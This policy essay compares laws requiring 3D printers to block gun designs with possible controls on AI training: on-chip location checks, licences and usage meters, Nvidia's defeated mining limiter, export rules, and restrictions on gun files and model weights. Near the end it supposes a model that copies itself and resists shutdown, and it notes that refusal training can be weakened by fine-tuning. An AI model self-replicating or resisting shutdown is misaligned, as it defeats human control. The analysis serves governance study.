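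Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which makes software for comparing 3D shapes, told Lieb that the method is mature and "ready to be applied to this problem". Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, said in ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026) that the law could be "a complete game changer". The Association of 3D Printing also supports both states' measures, but its chairman, Bill Decker, expects them to fail and considers them mostly a political statement.

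### Telling a gun part from a door part

Weinberg (2026), who used to oversee trust and safety at a large 3D printing service, considers two ways of recognising a gun part. Software could try to work out what a part is for, or compare it with a library of known designs.

Recognizing gun parts is very difficult because a part's shape doesn't reveal its purpose. Expensive engineering programs can calculate where a spring will wear out, but not whether it belongs in a door, a shock absorber or a catapult. A gun's safety switch looks much like a switch for a door. Weinberg wrote in February 2026 that no software could reliably make these distinctions.

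Comparison with a library is more practical, but somebody has to decide how close a match must be. Requiring a nearly exact match would miss gun parts that differ from the designs in the library, while allowing a looser one would catch more of them but also block more harmless objects. Civil-liberties groups expect the software to refuse toys and film props, and Rory Mir of EFF adds pipes and wall hooks. The method would probably work better on a complete frame, which has a fairly distinctive shape, than on a small lever or spring.

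Even a low error rate would affect many people. If 3 million printers each do 50 jobs a year, that makes 150 million jobs, and software that wrongly refused one harmless job in 1,000 would refuse about 150,000 of them. Most of those users could explain what they were making, but nobody would be there to ask them, the way a DNA company can ask a customer about a suspicious order.

Nobody appears to have published a test showing both how many gun parts a commercial blocking product misses and how many harmless parts it refuses. All3DP's *Lawmakers vs Logic* looked into a Spanish company's product that several bills cite as a solution and found only a 2024 press release. Neither Physna's confidence in its method nor Weinberg's scepticism is a substitute for such figures. A useful test would include gun designs new to the software and a large sample of ordinary prints. The June version of the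 California bill would have required standards for both error rates. The final text leaves that to ASTM and the justice department.

### The owner's control of the software

Weinberg's second objection is that a block would not stay in place even if it could recognise guns. Desktop printers descend from open-source designs, and their owners expect to be able to repair, modify and reprogram them. Some people build printers from published plans. In *3D Printer Surveillance*, the security expert Schneier (2026) compares such blocks to digital rights management, the locks that media companies put on films and music. Both are meant to stop a general-purpose computer in its owner's home from doing one particular thing.

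A manufacturer could make the block harder to remove by building a printer that accepts only files digitally signed by approved software. EFF expects many manufacturers to do this. The rule would be most effective on these printers, but hobbyists would be least likely to want one. The signature requirement would tie customers to the manufacturer's slicer, even after the company stopped updating it or went out of business. Fabbaloo's *EFF Criticizes Proposed US Laws Mandating Software Controls on 3D Printers* also warns that volunteers, on whom much of the progress in 3D printing has depended, could no longer develop software for these machines.

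EFF also argued that an earlier version of AB 2047 would criminalise open-source alternatives. By June that was an overstatement, because the proposed crime required intent to make guns or help others make them unlawfully, and the committee's staff thought it unlikely to apply to ordinary hobbyists. The final law contains no such crime. New York's printer provisions don't make removing the block an offence either, although making the gun is still illegal in both states.

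### Scanning every print

The software has to examine every file to find the few that contain gun designs. EFF and the coalition of civil-liberties groups that opposed AB 2047 call this surveillance. They argue that printers lack the computing power to do the comparison themselves, so users would have to send their designs to the manufacturer's server or use software connected to it. Those designs might include a medical device, an unreleased product or equipment for a protest. Weinberg compares this scanning to requiring a phone company to listen to every call in case someone is planning bank fraud.

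The strength of this objection depends on where the check runs. A slicer on the user's computer could download the library and compare files without uploading them. But every user would then have a copy of the library, which would need protection because a collection of gun designs is itself dangerous. Screening companies already use cryptography to check DNA orders without seeing the sequence. Something similar might be possible for 3D shapes, but neither state requires it.

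Critics also worry that the list of forbidden objects would grow. Once every printer checks files against a library, a company could demand that the library block copies of its spare parts, and a government could add objects it considers obscene. Neither law permits this, but a legislature could allow it later much more easily than it could create the system from nothing.

The bill's constitutionality is uncertain. The Judiciary Committee's analysis found little risk under the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, because the bill regulates machines rather than guns. Its conclusion on the First Amendment was more tentative. US courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, so requiring manufacturers to install particular code might count as compelled speech. That argument is weaker because the code mainly controls a machine.

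### Costs for schools and small firms

A manufacturer would have to develop or license the detection software, keep it up to date and test it on every model. A large company can spread that cost over more printers than a small one can. The California Rifle and Pistol Association predicted higher prices and harm to small businesses, teaching and hobbies unrelated to guns. A school that uses its printers offline would have to connect them regularly if the software required it.

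The opponents in June included hackerspaces, repair groups and several small aerospace firms. At the time, an exemption covered printer models made and sold only for engineering companies. Many small firms buy ordinary consumer printers, so it would not have helped them. The August amendments removed this exemption, and the law now covers industrial machines unless the department exempts them.

Not all schools see the rule as a burden. Everytown's *Leading the Way* lists the California Federation of Teachers and the San Diego County School Boards Association among the bill's supporters. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the cost per printer, which would depend largely on whether the check needs extra hardware or only a change to the slicing software.

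### Why copiers refuse banknotes

Legislators have some reason to think a machine can refuse a forbidden job. Many colour copiers, scanners and image-editing programs already refuse to reproduce banknotes. Central banks developed the detection software and offered it to manufacturers. Many adopted it voluntarily, and no law required every owner to accept it.

A banknote is much easier to recognise than a gun part. A country has only a few banknote designs in circulation at a time, and the central bank controls all of them. It can print a pattern on its notes that helps copiers recognise them. Nobody controls the design of gun parts, and new designs appear all the time.

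A counterfeiter also has to make something that looks like a real note. The more a copy differs from the original, the less likely the software is to detect it, but the less likely a shop is to accept it. A gun part, by contrast, only has to work, so changing its appearance need not make it less useful.

The market for copiers helped as well. Weinberg, who says he is no expert on banknotes, points out that relatively few companies make ordinary printers and that they discourage customers from modifying them. These companies also gave up very little by cooperating, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to make a realistic copy of a banknote. When the software wrongly blocks an image, the user usually loses only that image. Makers of 3D printers have more competitors, and many of their customers want a machine they can modify.

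The banknote control doesn't have to be perfect either. It deters casual counterfeiters, while shops, banks and the police still look for false notes made by other means. Supporters of the printer laws hope for roughly the same result, but a block on printers would have to recognise thousands of possible shapes to achieve it.

### Is a training run more like a banknote or a gun part?

An AI training run is like a gun part in that its danger depends on what the result can do. No central authority designs dangerous models or puts a recognisable mark on them. Two developers could use different programs, data and model sizes and still produce models with the same dangerous ability, so a library of past training runs would be of little help in recognising the next dangerous one.

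A dangerous training job is harder to recognize than a dangerous print job in one respect. A 3D file describes the complete object, so an expert can at least examine its shape before printing starts, but a training job doesn't show in advance what the finished model will be able to do.

The hardware industry is closer to the banknote case. The few companies that design powerful graphics cards keep much of their technology proprietary, so they could probably build a control that is harder to remove than one on an open-source printer. But even a control that nobody could remove would still need a way to identify which jobs to refuse.

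A chip designer could simplify the control by having it look for any very long training job, without trying to judge the model. A frontier-level run would keep a gaming card busy for about a year, much longer than a typical gaming session. This would be more like detecting a banknote, because the control would not have to predict what the finished model could do. However, it would also block harmless work, such as a biologist spending months training a model to identify birdsong.

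## Controls built into AI chips

A control built into an AI chip is usually called a hardware-enabled mechanism. It could stop a gaming card from running any year-long training job, report where a chip is or how much work it has done, or switch the chip off. The published versions were mostly designed for data centres. Their designers wanted to stop smuggling or to let one country check that another was keeping a treaty, and they assumed that the chips would belong to companies or states with thousands of them.

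*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to working. Those that governments could use today are mostly administrative, such as billing records, inspections and export licences. Most mechanisms that would act inside the chip still need years of research. Four kinds could in principle apply to a desktop computer.

| Mechanism | What it could establish | What it presumes about the owner | Stage in December 2026 |
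|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is | Keeps the chip online and can't fake its answers | Shipped as software for data-centre chips; Nvidia plans to require it from some customers |
| Expiring licence | That an authority has recently approved the chip's use | Has to ask for renewals and can't alter the chip | Published designs |
| Limit on linking chips | That a chip is not part of a large, fast cluster | Needs many chips | Chips with slower links shipped to China; limits tied to approved groups exist only on paper |
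| Usage report | How much computing a chip has done | Reports every chip and can't change the count | Voluntary monitoring software shipped; tamper-resistant meters exist only on paper |

### Checking where a chip is

To verify a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the chip can be at most 600 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. Measurements from several servers narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

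The method can usually tell which country a chip is in, but not which building. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A well-equipped owner might also be able to fake a chip's location. Even a correct location doesn't reveal who is using the chip, since its owner may be renting it to someone on another continent.

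### Licences that expire

Under a licensing scheme, a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a current digital licence signed by an authority. One design described by the research organisation RAND would cut a chip to 1 per cent of its speed when the licence expired. Intel has sold a similar service that lets customers pay to switch on features already built into their processors.

The most detailed design puts thousands of small licence checkers across the chip, each controlling a circuit the chip needs to work. Each checker needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would need at most 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. Another design uses one separate processor in a sealed enclosure, which inspects everything that enters or leaves the AI chip and erases its secrets if someone breaks in. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands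 of exposed checkers, but nobody has published figures for how much the enclosed design would slow the chip down.

A licence lets the authority refuse a particular owner but doesn't show what the chip is doing, so it is useful only if the authority has some reason to suspect that owner. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through compute, still called remote enforcement of this kind "highly speculative" in 2024.

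### Limits on linking chips

Training a frontier model means dividing the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A chip with slow connections to other chips could still do a lot of useful work on its own, but it would be poorly suited to a large cluster. One proposal, which came out of a US Commerce Department request for comments, would limit a chip's communication outside an approved group to less than one gigabyte a second.

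Nvidia has already sold chips with a crude built-in control, a limit on how fast they communicate with other chips. The US export controls of October 2022 applied only to chips with both high computing speed and fast links to other chips, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 with slower links for Chinese customers. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed condition, which brought both chips under the controls.

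Limits on communication between chips are becoming less useful as training methods are developed that need less of it. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights using machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Nobody has published an analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training without also hindering legitimate scientific computing.

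### Reports of use

The H100 already counts its operations, its memory traffic and the power it draws. Its engineers added these counters to help find faults, and the chip's owner may be able to interfere with them. A regulator would need a meter that the owner could not alter. Ansari thinks such a meter still requires research. Barnett and two colleagues had earlier found no working prototype of such on-chip controls.

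Usage meters would suit current laws well, because the EU and US states set their thresholds in numbers of computing operations. The regulator would still have to add up the counts from every chip in a training run without counting any operation twice.

A count of operations doesn't reveal their purpose either. In data centres, software has used signs such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. The users were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the software on people trying to hide what they were doing.

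### Nvidia's software and the bill in Congress

In 2025, Nvidia introduced optional software that estimates which country a chip is in, initially for its Blackwell generation, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. Wccftech reported that Nvidia had confirmed there was no kill switch.

The software is now part of a free service called Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia, the service shows data-centre operators how busy their chips are, how much power they draw and whether any are failing. It also runs a daily cryptographic check that nobody has tampered with a chip's configuration, though only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It can't change anything on the customer's machine. The service covers only data-centre chips, which excludes the RTX 5090 gaming card even though it is also part of the Blackwell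 generation.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence service compulsory for neoclouds (companies that buy AI chips to rent them out) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service monitors more than 100,000 chips, which is fewer than the median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a customer that refuses.

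Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to prevent smuggling. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, recalled the private reaction of Nvidia's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, but the software Nvidia was already shipping makes Foster's account believable, at least for rough location checks on data-centre chips.

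The draft would accept inspections of the buildings where chips are kept, statements from the companies that hold the chips, or signals from the chips themselves, so it would not necessarily require anything built into the chips.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval the bills needed before joining the package, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The Chip Security Act is therefore likely to become law, but by 4 December neither chamber had voted on the package. The Act would have the Commerce Department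 require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad, but it would not affect domestic purchases.

### The mining limiter

The largest attempt so far to stop gaming cards from doing one kind of work was Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining in 2021. Gaming cards were scarce early that year, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network paid them for repeating a certain calculation. Nvidia wanted to keep cards available for gamers and sell miners a separate line of products. It designed the GeForce RTX 3060, which went on sale that February, to detect the Ethereum calculation and run it at about half speed. Nvidia said the chip, its firmware and its driver (the program through which the computer controls the card) checked one another, so owners could not remove the limit.

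The limit held for less than three weeks. In March, Nvidia admitted that it had accidentally published a driver that removed the limit in some cases. It withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it. In May, Nvidia introduced a stronger limit on new cards, including faster models. By August, miners had reached about 70 per cent of full speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored all of it. Ethereum ended mining that September, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

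Hackers also stole internal files from Nvidia in February 2022 and demanded that it remove the limiter. The files they published included two of the certificates Nvidia had used to sign its software. The keys to a national licensing scheme would be a much more attractive target.

This is discouraging because limiting mining was easier than limiting AI training would be. Nvidia's limiter had to recognise one known calculation, whereas training takes many forms and developers keep changing them. A mistake would only have slowed down somebody's program, and Nvidia could change the design without waiting for a regulator.

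A control designed into the chip from the start would probably last longer than Nvidia's mining limiter, which relied partly on software that Nvidia had to keep updating. Nvidia was also protecting a marketing decision and had little to lose when the limiter failed. Miners had a strong reason to defeat it because they earned money every day they ran a card at full speed, and far fewer people want to build a dangerous model. But a limit on training would also annoy many students, researchers and hobbyists. If one of them published a way to remove it, a dangerous user could copy the method.

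### Gaming cards under export control

Export controls have changed what gaming cards can do without requiring the card to recognise how it is being used. The October 2022 rule did not cover gaming cards because their links to other chips were slow. The October 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test and set a limit of 4,800 points on a scale that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The RTX 4090 scores about 5,300. At the end of 2023 Nvidia launched a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with 11 per cent fewer processing cores and a score just under the limit.

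The RTX 5090 D, which Nvidia launched in China in January 2025, has as many general graphics cores as the standard RTX 5090 but 29 per cent less AI performance by Nvidia's own rating. So a manufacturer can make a card worse at AI while leaving it nearly as good for most games. A permanent reduction like this doesn't need an internet connection, a licence or any information about the owner.

However, a 29 per cent reduction would hardly matter to someone training at home. If the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fourfold a year, the reduction delays the date when one card is enough by three months, or by less than two months if the cost falls tenfold a year. To delay that date by two years, the manufacturer would have to make the card 16 times slower at training in the first case and 100 times slower in the second. Such a card would also be nearly useless for running AI models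 at home, as many people now want to do, and for the AI features that many games use to draw their images.

### One card in a private home

Limits on linking chips have no effect once a single machine is enough to train a dangerous model. Before then, they might delay a home trainer by the one to two years that using ten cards together would save. Nvidia has left the connector for fast links off its top gaming cards since the RTX 4090, but cards in the same computer can still communicate through the motherboard.

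Location checks don't help much either. They help enforce export controls, since a chip found in a country it's barred from is evidence of a violation, but someone could train a dangerous model on a gaming card in a Chicago flat, where the card is allowed to be.

A usage meter looks more promising, because someone who plays games for three hours a day uses a card for only an eighth of the time that a year-long training run would. A limit set at a quarter of a year's full use would not affect most gamers, but it would stop an animator who renders films overnight, a volunteer who donates computing time to protein research and anyone who keeps an AI assistant running on their own machine. Ansari cites a warning that lowering metering thresholds far enough to catch small AI systems would disrupt much harmless academic and business work. The authority would also need a register of owners to know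 which cards belong to the same person.

Protection against tampering is also weaker in a home, where a trainer only has to alter one chip and nobody is going to inspect it. Ansari argues that the protection doesn't have to be perfect, because even a state with a specialised laboratory could not afford to alter thousands of chips one by one, and inspectors might later find traces of the attempt. This is reassuring only if the concern is a government hiding a large cluster.

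Many owners would object even to a control that worked. A card that needs regular permission to run is useless without an internet connection, and it could stop working for good if the company that issues the licences closed. The system's operator could switch off millions of private computers by mistake or on a government's orders, and so could anyone who broke into the system. In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia and asked whether its H20 chip contained tracking or remote shut-off features. Nvidia denied this, and the following month its chief security officer argued publicly that a kill switch would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. Ansari considers remote shut-off harder politically than technically, because it would give the few countries that control chip production power over everyone else's computers.

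People do accept some controls of this kind. Game consoles run only approved software, and a phone's owner can lock it remotely after a theft. But the phone lock protects the owner, and console buyers know about the restriction when they buy. People usually buy a desktop computer because it can run anything.

### New cards and old cards

Defenders of hardware controls can reply that chip making remains concentrated enough for a government to tell manufacturers what to build. Fewer than two dozen factories could make reasonably advanced chips in 2023, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were at the leading edge. Gaming cards also can't yet train a frontier model, so there is still time to build controls into new ones.

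It is hard to say whether these controls could be in place in time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies started now, enough chips would be in use between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. If the largest models of 2026 take 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP to train, which is a guess, one card could train an equally capable model by about the middle of 2032 if costs fall tenfold a year, or by the end of 2035 if they fall fourfold. The chip industry may also become less concentrated. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and one study Ansari cites found that export controls can backfire if they are strict enough to push a rival to innovate faster.

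Cards sold before the control arrives are the larger difficulty. Suppose that two years from now every new card has a control nobody can remove. The best unrestricted card would then be one sold just before the change. It would be about 2.2 times as fast as today's best card at the same price, if performance at a given price keeps growing by 49 per cent a year. As training methods improve, that card will eventually be fast enough to train a model with dangerous capabilities, even though the card itself gets no faster.

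For a run of GPT-4's size, the control would delay home training by about 19 months if the overall cost falls fourfold a year, but by only four months if it falls tenfold. For every year the control comes before home training, the delay grows by five months at the slower rate and two and a half at the faster one. So governments would have to act very early to gain much, and even then they would only postpone home training. Although old cards break down and good ones will become scarcer, a home trainer needs only one good card.

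The delay would be more valuable if progress in methods slowed. Further cost reductions would then have to come mostly from faster chips, and people with old cards would fall further behind.

### Renting instead of buying

Barnett proposes to limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and promote cloud access instead. That would avoid much of this problem because the chips would stay in a small number of large data centres that governments can track. Anyone could still rent time on the chips.

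Several of the objections to on-chip controls no longer apply when a large cloud company owns the chips. Such a company has much more to lose than an individual if it tampers with them, and it already keeps the records a regulator would want. Ansari rates using billing data and cutting off customers as both possible today. A cloud company can also replace its old hardware on a schedule, which nobody can make a private owner do.

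Barnett writes about AI chips in general and doesn't say how powerful a gaming card would have to be for the limit to apply. The proposal would do little about home training unless it covered gaming cards. If it did, people could still play games through a streaming service such as Nvidia's GeForce Now, which rents out gaming computers, but they would need a fast, reliable connection and would have to keep paying for as long as they wanted to play. People who now work on confidential designs or medical images at home would have to send them to another company's computer.

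US rules have started to treat renting out chips abroad somewhat like exporting them. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. Data centres outside the United States need a licence to supply companies based in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, or about 760 H100s by the measure used in the export rules. The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to five countries where the department sees a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. A sales executive at a US server company with a base in Malaysia told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced additional compliance requirements.

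The same 760 chips could do in less than two and a half hours what would take one gaming card a year. Regulators could lower the limit, but renting enough computing power for a job that could be done at home costs only about $5,300, so they would have to monitor a very large number of ordinary customers.

Nvidia may be able to impose stricter terms than a government could. According to Faisal, it now asks neoclouds for their customer lists before it allocates chips, and can take chips back if a data centre is late. The neoclouds accept these terms because demand exceeds supply. Makers of gaming cards have no similar leverage over people who already own one.

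### Barnett's case for acting early

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett considers how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development even if they came to agree they should. The paper starts from a possible international agreement to ban training above a set amount of compute. Governments would bring all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track newly made chips and restrict research that could make the ban ineffective. Barnett then asks which developments would make such an agreement unworkable, and whether governments could undo them.

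Some failures of chip controls would be fairly easy to undo. If owners found ways to deceive the monitoring, governments could demand more intrusive checks or, as a last resort, disconnect the chips. Losing track of hardware would be difficult to reverse, because officials would have to find chips already scattered among many owners. The spread of better training methods would be almost impossible to reverse, because a published method can't be made secret again.

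Barnett recommends acting early mainly because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until a developer has trained it. Governments may therefore pass a point of no return without noticing. Tracking chips now, keeping production concentrated and selling fewer chips to small buyers would keep the option of control open, at what Barnett considers a relatively small cost. The location checks would have to run continuously, and a chip whose location couldn't be verified would not work.

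The argument is strongest for data-centre chips, most of which are already in a few large sites, where tracking would inconvenience few people. It is weaker for gaming cards, because controls on them would affect tens of millions of buyers a year and might gain a delay of only months. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify the controls, since one could make a similar case for restricting almost any new technology before anybody knew whether it was dangerous. How far governments should go to keep the option depends on how likely they are to need it. Barnett accepts that the measures are less useful to a government that would tolerate more risk, such as one that relied mainly on making developers liable for harm.

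Barnett concedes that compute governance would probably end if a single consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Hardware controls also can't prevent this, because better training methods would work on cards people already own. Barnett's plan therefore restricts research as well as chips.

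## Controlling files, model weights and research

The research restriction in Barnett's plan is a form of information control, a rule that limits who may publish, share or hold knowledge. Governments could apply such a rule to a finished design, like the file for a printed gun or the weights of a trained model. They could also apply it to a hazardous dataset that could be used to train a dangerous model, or to general knowledge that makes production cheap, like a better training method.

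A finished gun design is ready to use on the right machine, whereas someone with a hazardous dataset still has to train a model on it. Banning a particular gun file deprives the public of very little, but banning better training methods would affect nearly everyone who works on AI, because those methods are useful for harmless and dangerous models alike. Yet the same methods could bring frontier-level training within one person's budget.

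### The gun files of 2013

Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation founded by Cody Wilson, began publishing gun files in 2012. On 5 May 2013 it posted the files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. Three days later the State Department asked it to remove them, and it complied. By then more than 100,000 people had downloaded the design, according to *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (Blackman, 2020). Blackman is a law professor who represents the organisation.

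No federal law specifically banned posting gun files. The State Department relied on the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which lets the president control exports of weapons and of technical data about them. Foreigners could download the files, so the department argued that putting them online was an export and required its prior approval. Federal law allowed Americans to make such guns for their own use.

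Defense Distributed asked the department which files it controlled. The department took nearly two years to answer, and did so only after Defense Distributed sued in 2015, according to EFF, which supported the organisation in court. It decided that most of the files needed a licence. EFF objected that a publisher could not challenge such a decision in court.

In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the licensing rule while the case continued. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, Judge Davis (2016) upheld the lower court's view that national security, for the time being, outweighed the organisation's constitutional interests. The court did not decide whether the files were speech.

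### From a settlement to an export licence

In 2018 the State Department settled the case and agreed to take gun files off its list of controlled weapons. Gun-control groups and state attorneys general went to court to stop the settlement. Blackman argued four emergency motions in five days and won the first three, but a federal court in Seattle then blocked the settlement. Nineteen states eventually joined the Seattle case, according to Lawfare. People downloaded the files thousands of times while they were briefly back online before the court acted. The court later ruled that the government's attempt to release the files had broken federal law, according to the Washington State Attorney General's *Court agrees with AG Ferguson*.

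The Trump administration tried again in January 2020, with rules that moved control of the files to the Commerce Department. A second injunction blocked the move that March. The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction in April 2021 in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, with Judge Nelson (2021) writing the opinion and one judge dissenting.

The Washington State Attorney General overstated the effect of the transfer in warning that it would effectively allow unlimited distribution. Since May 2021, anyone who wants to post certain gun files online has needed a Commerce Department licence, according to the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021). The requirement covers files that software can turn, with little or no extra work, into instructions for making a complete gun or its frame or receiver. But it is an export control and does little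 to stop Americans from passing files to one another privately.

### State laws on sharing and possession

States have gone further than the federal government. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed, which took its files offline and mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November the state made it a crime to distribute gun-printing files to anyone in New Jersey who is not a licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed resumed distributing files online in 2020, but it now screens visitors and refuses people abroad and unlicensed people in New Jersey.

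California has had a similar ban since 2023. New York's 2026 budget, which also contained the law on blocking technology in printers, made it a felony to distribute or sell gun-printing code without both a gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence. Farrar reports a concern that journalists and researchers who study ghost guns could be prosecuted as a result.

New Jersey went further in 2026 and barred unlicensed people from possessing the files, according to States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms*. The Australian state of New South Wales has punished possession with up to 14 years in prison since 2015. A 2023 Canadian law makes possession a crime only if the person intends to make or traffic guns, with a maximum sentence of ten years. The Canadian law is safer for a curious student or a reporter, but prosecutors have to prove what the person meant to do with the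 file.

Making it a crime to possess the design file for a printable gun lets police act before anyone prints the gun. They still have to find the file, which is small and looks like any other until somebody opens it. They are most likely to find one when they search a computer for another reason.

### Is a gun file speech?

The First Amendment limits the power of US governments to ban the publication of information. Federal appeals courts have disagreed for 25 years about when the amendment covers computer code.

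| Case | Code in dispute | Does the First Amendment cover it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein*, Ninth Circuit, 1999 | An encryption program, in the form people can read | Yes, because cryptographers used such code to express ideas | The court withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place |
| *Junger*, Sixth Circuit, 2000 | An encryption program, in the form people can read | Yes, as for all code in that form | The case went back to a lower court |
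| *Corley*, Second Circuit, 2001 | A program that unlocks DVDs | Yes, when programmers can understand it | The court upheld the ban, which targeted what the program did |
| *Defense Distributed*, Third Circuit, 2026 | Gun-printing files | It depends on how people use the code | The court dismissed the challenge to New Jersey's law |

In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote that "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use falls outside the First Amendment. A court has to consider what form the code takes, who is communicating with whom, and whether the code is meant to express an idea, perform a task or both. *Junger* had compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Krause rejected the comparison because a score has no purely functional use. She preferred to compare code to a navigational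 chart, which courts have treated as a product even though it conveys information.

The court did not decide whether gun files are speech. Defense Distributed's complaint listed file types and called them expressive, but it did not explain what each type did or who would read it. The trial judge had offered the organisation a chance to add those details, but it declined. The ruling leaves New Jersey's law in force, though a publisher that supplied them could still challenge it. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protecting their code, since the court accepted that some code counts as speech.

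Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to adopt the *Junger* approach, under which the First Amendment would cover the files from the start and their function would matter only when a court weighed the government's reasons for restricting them. The organisation also points out that the files do nothing by themselves; someone has to supply the software, the machine and the judgement to use them. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's online case record, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), which shows no decision yet on whether the Court will hear the case. The Court's 2025 ruling on gun kits does not settle the matter because, as Farrar notes, it dealt with physical parts, not instructions.

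Under Krause's test, a model's weights would probably be easier to regulate than a research paper. Weights are billions of numbers that no one can read as a message, and people share them mostly so that a computer can run them. A paper explaining a cheaper training method is written for other researchers and is plainly speech. US law therefore gives the most protection to the kind of information that would do the most to make home training possible.

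### Whether the files stayed available

The 2013 takedown did not remove the files from the internet. In 2016 Davis noted that other websites were still sharing all the files that Defense Distributed had taken down. Blackman called the files "readily available" in 2020, and Defense Distributed, in its petition, counts millions of downloads from the periods when it published them openly. Blackman and Defense Distributed both have an interest in showing that bans are futile.

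California's government has no such interest, but its evidence agrees with theirs. In February 2026 the state sued a group of publishers in Florida, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney Chiu and Attorney General Bonta sue websites* (2026). The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that the group offered anyone online more than 150 designs for guns and illegal accessories. Investigators used a computer in San Francisco to download files nearly three years into California's ban. Bloomberg Law's *Bonta 'Ghost Gun' Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026) reports that one of the defendants has countersued on free-speech grounds.

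Once a file is popular, a takedown fails because any remaining copy can supply everyone else. If 99.9 per cent of the 100,000 people who downloaded the Liberator had deleted it, 100 copies would have remained.

Bans on distribution change the behaviour of publishers the authorities can identify. Defense Distributed took its files down when the government asked, and it still turns away unlicensed visitors from New Jersey. A ban may also discourage people who would print a gun only if the file were easy to find, though nobody appears to have measured how many such people there are.

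### Why a release cannot be recalled

Model weights are also files, and a developer that publishes them loses control of every copy. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can correct a dangerous fault by changing the model or shutting it down. After publishing the weights, a company can release a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it.

Barnett argues that a government may lose control of a dangerous model even before its release. Training puts copies of the weights on many chips, and the developer saves more copies along the way. A developer could delete them all and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. Even tamper-proof training records would not prove it, because someone might have extracted the weights directly from the hardware. Barnett considers verified deletion an unsolved problem and rates both training and releasing a catastrophically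 dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

If a developer shares the weights with only a few people, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but would struggle to confirm that nobody had made another copy. Recovery would be harder still if a future model could copy itself to new computers and resist attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse or shutting down the global internet. Even the pulse might fail, because some data centres are shielded against it.

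A government that wants to control weights has to act before anyone publishes them. It could require tests before release, or forbid the release of models above some level of danger. The few companies that train such models today could comply, though this would hurt the researchers and small firms that rely on open-weight models. A person who trained a model at home could ignore the rule, and the authorities might not learn of the model until it appeared online.

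### Leaving out dangerous data

A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and close the accounts of people who misuse it. If the company releases the weights, it can't do either for copies that run on other people's computers. A developer can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The released weights keep the effects of this training, but anyone with a copy can weaken them by training the model further.

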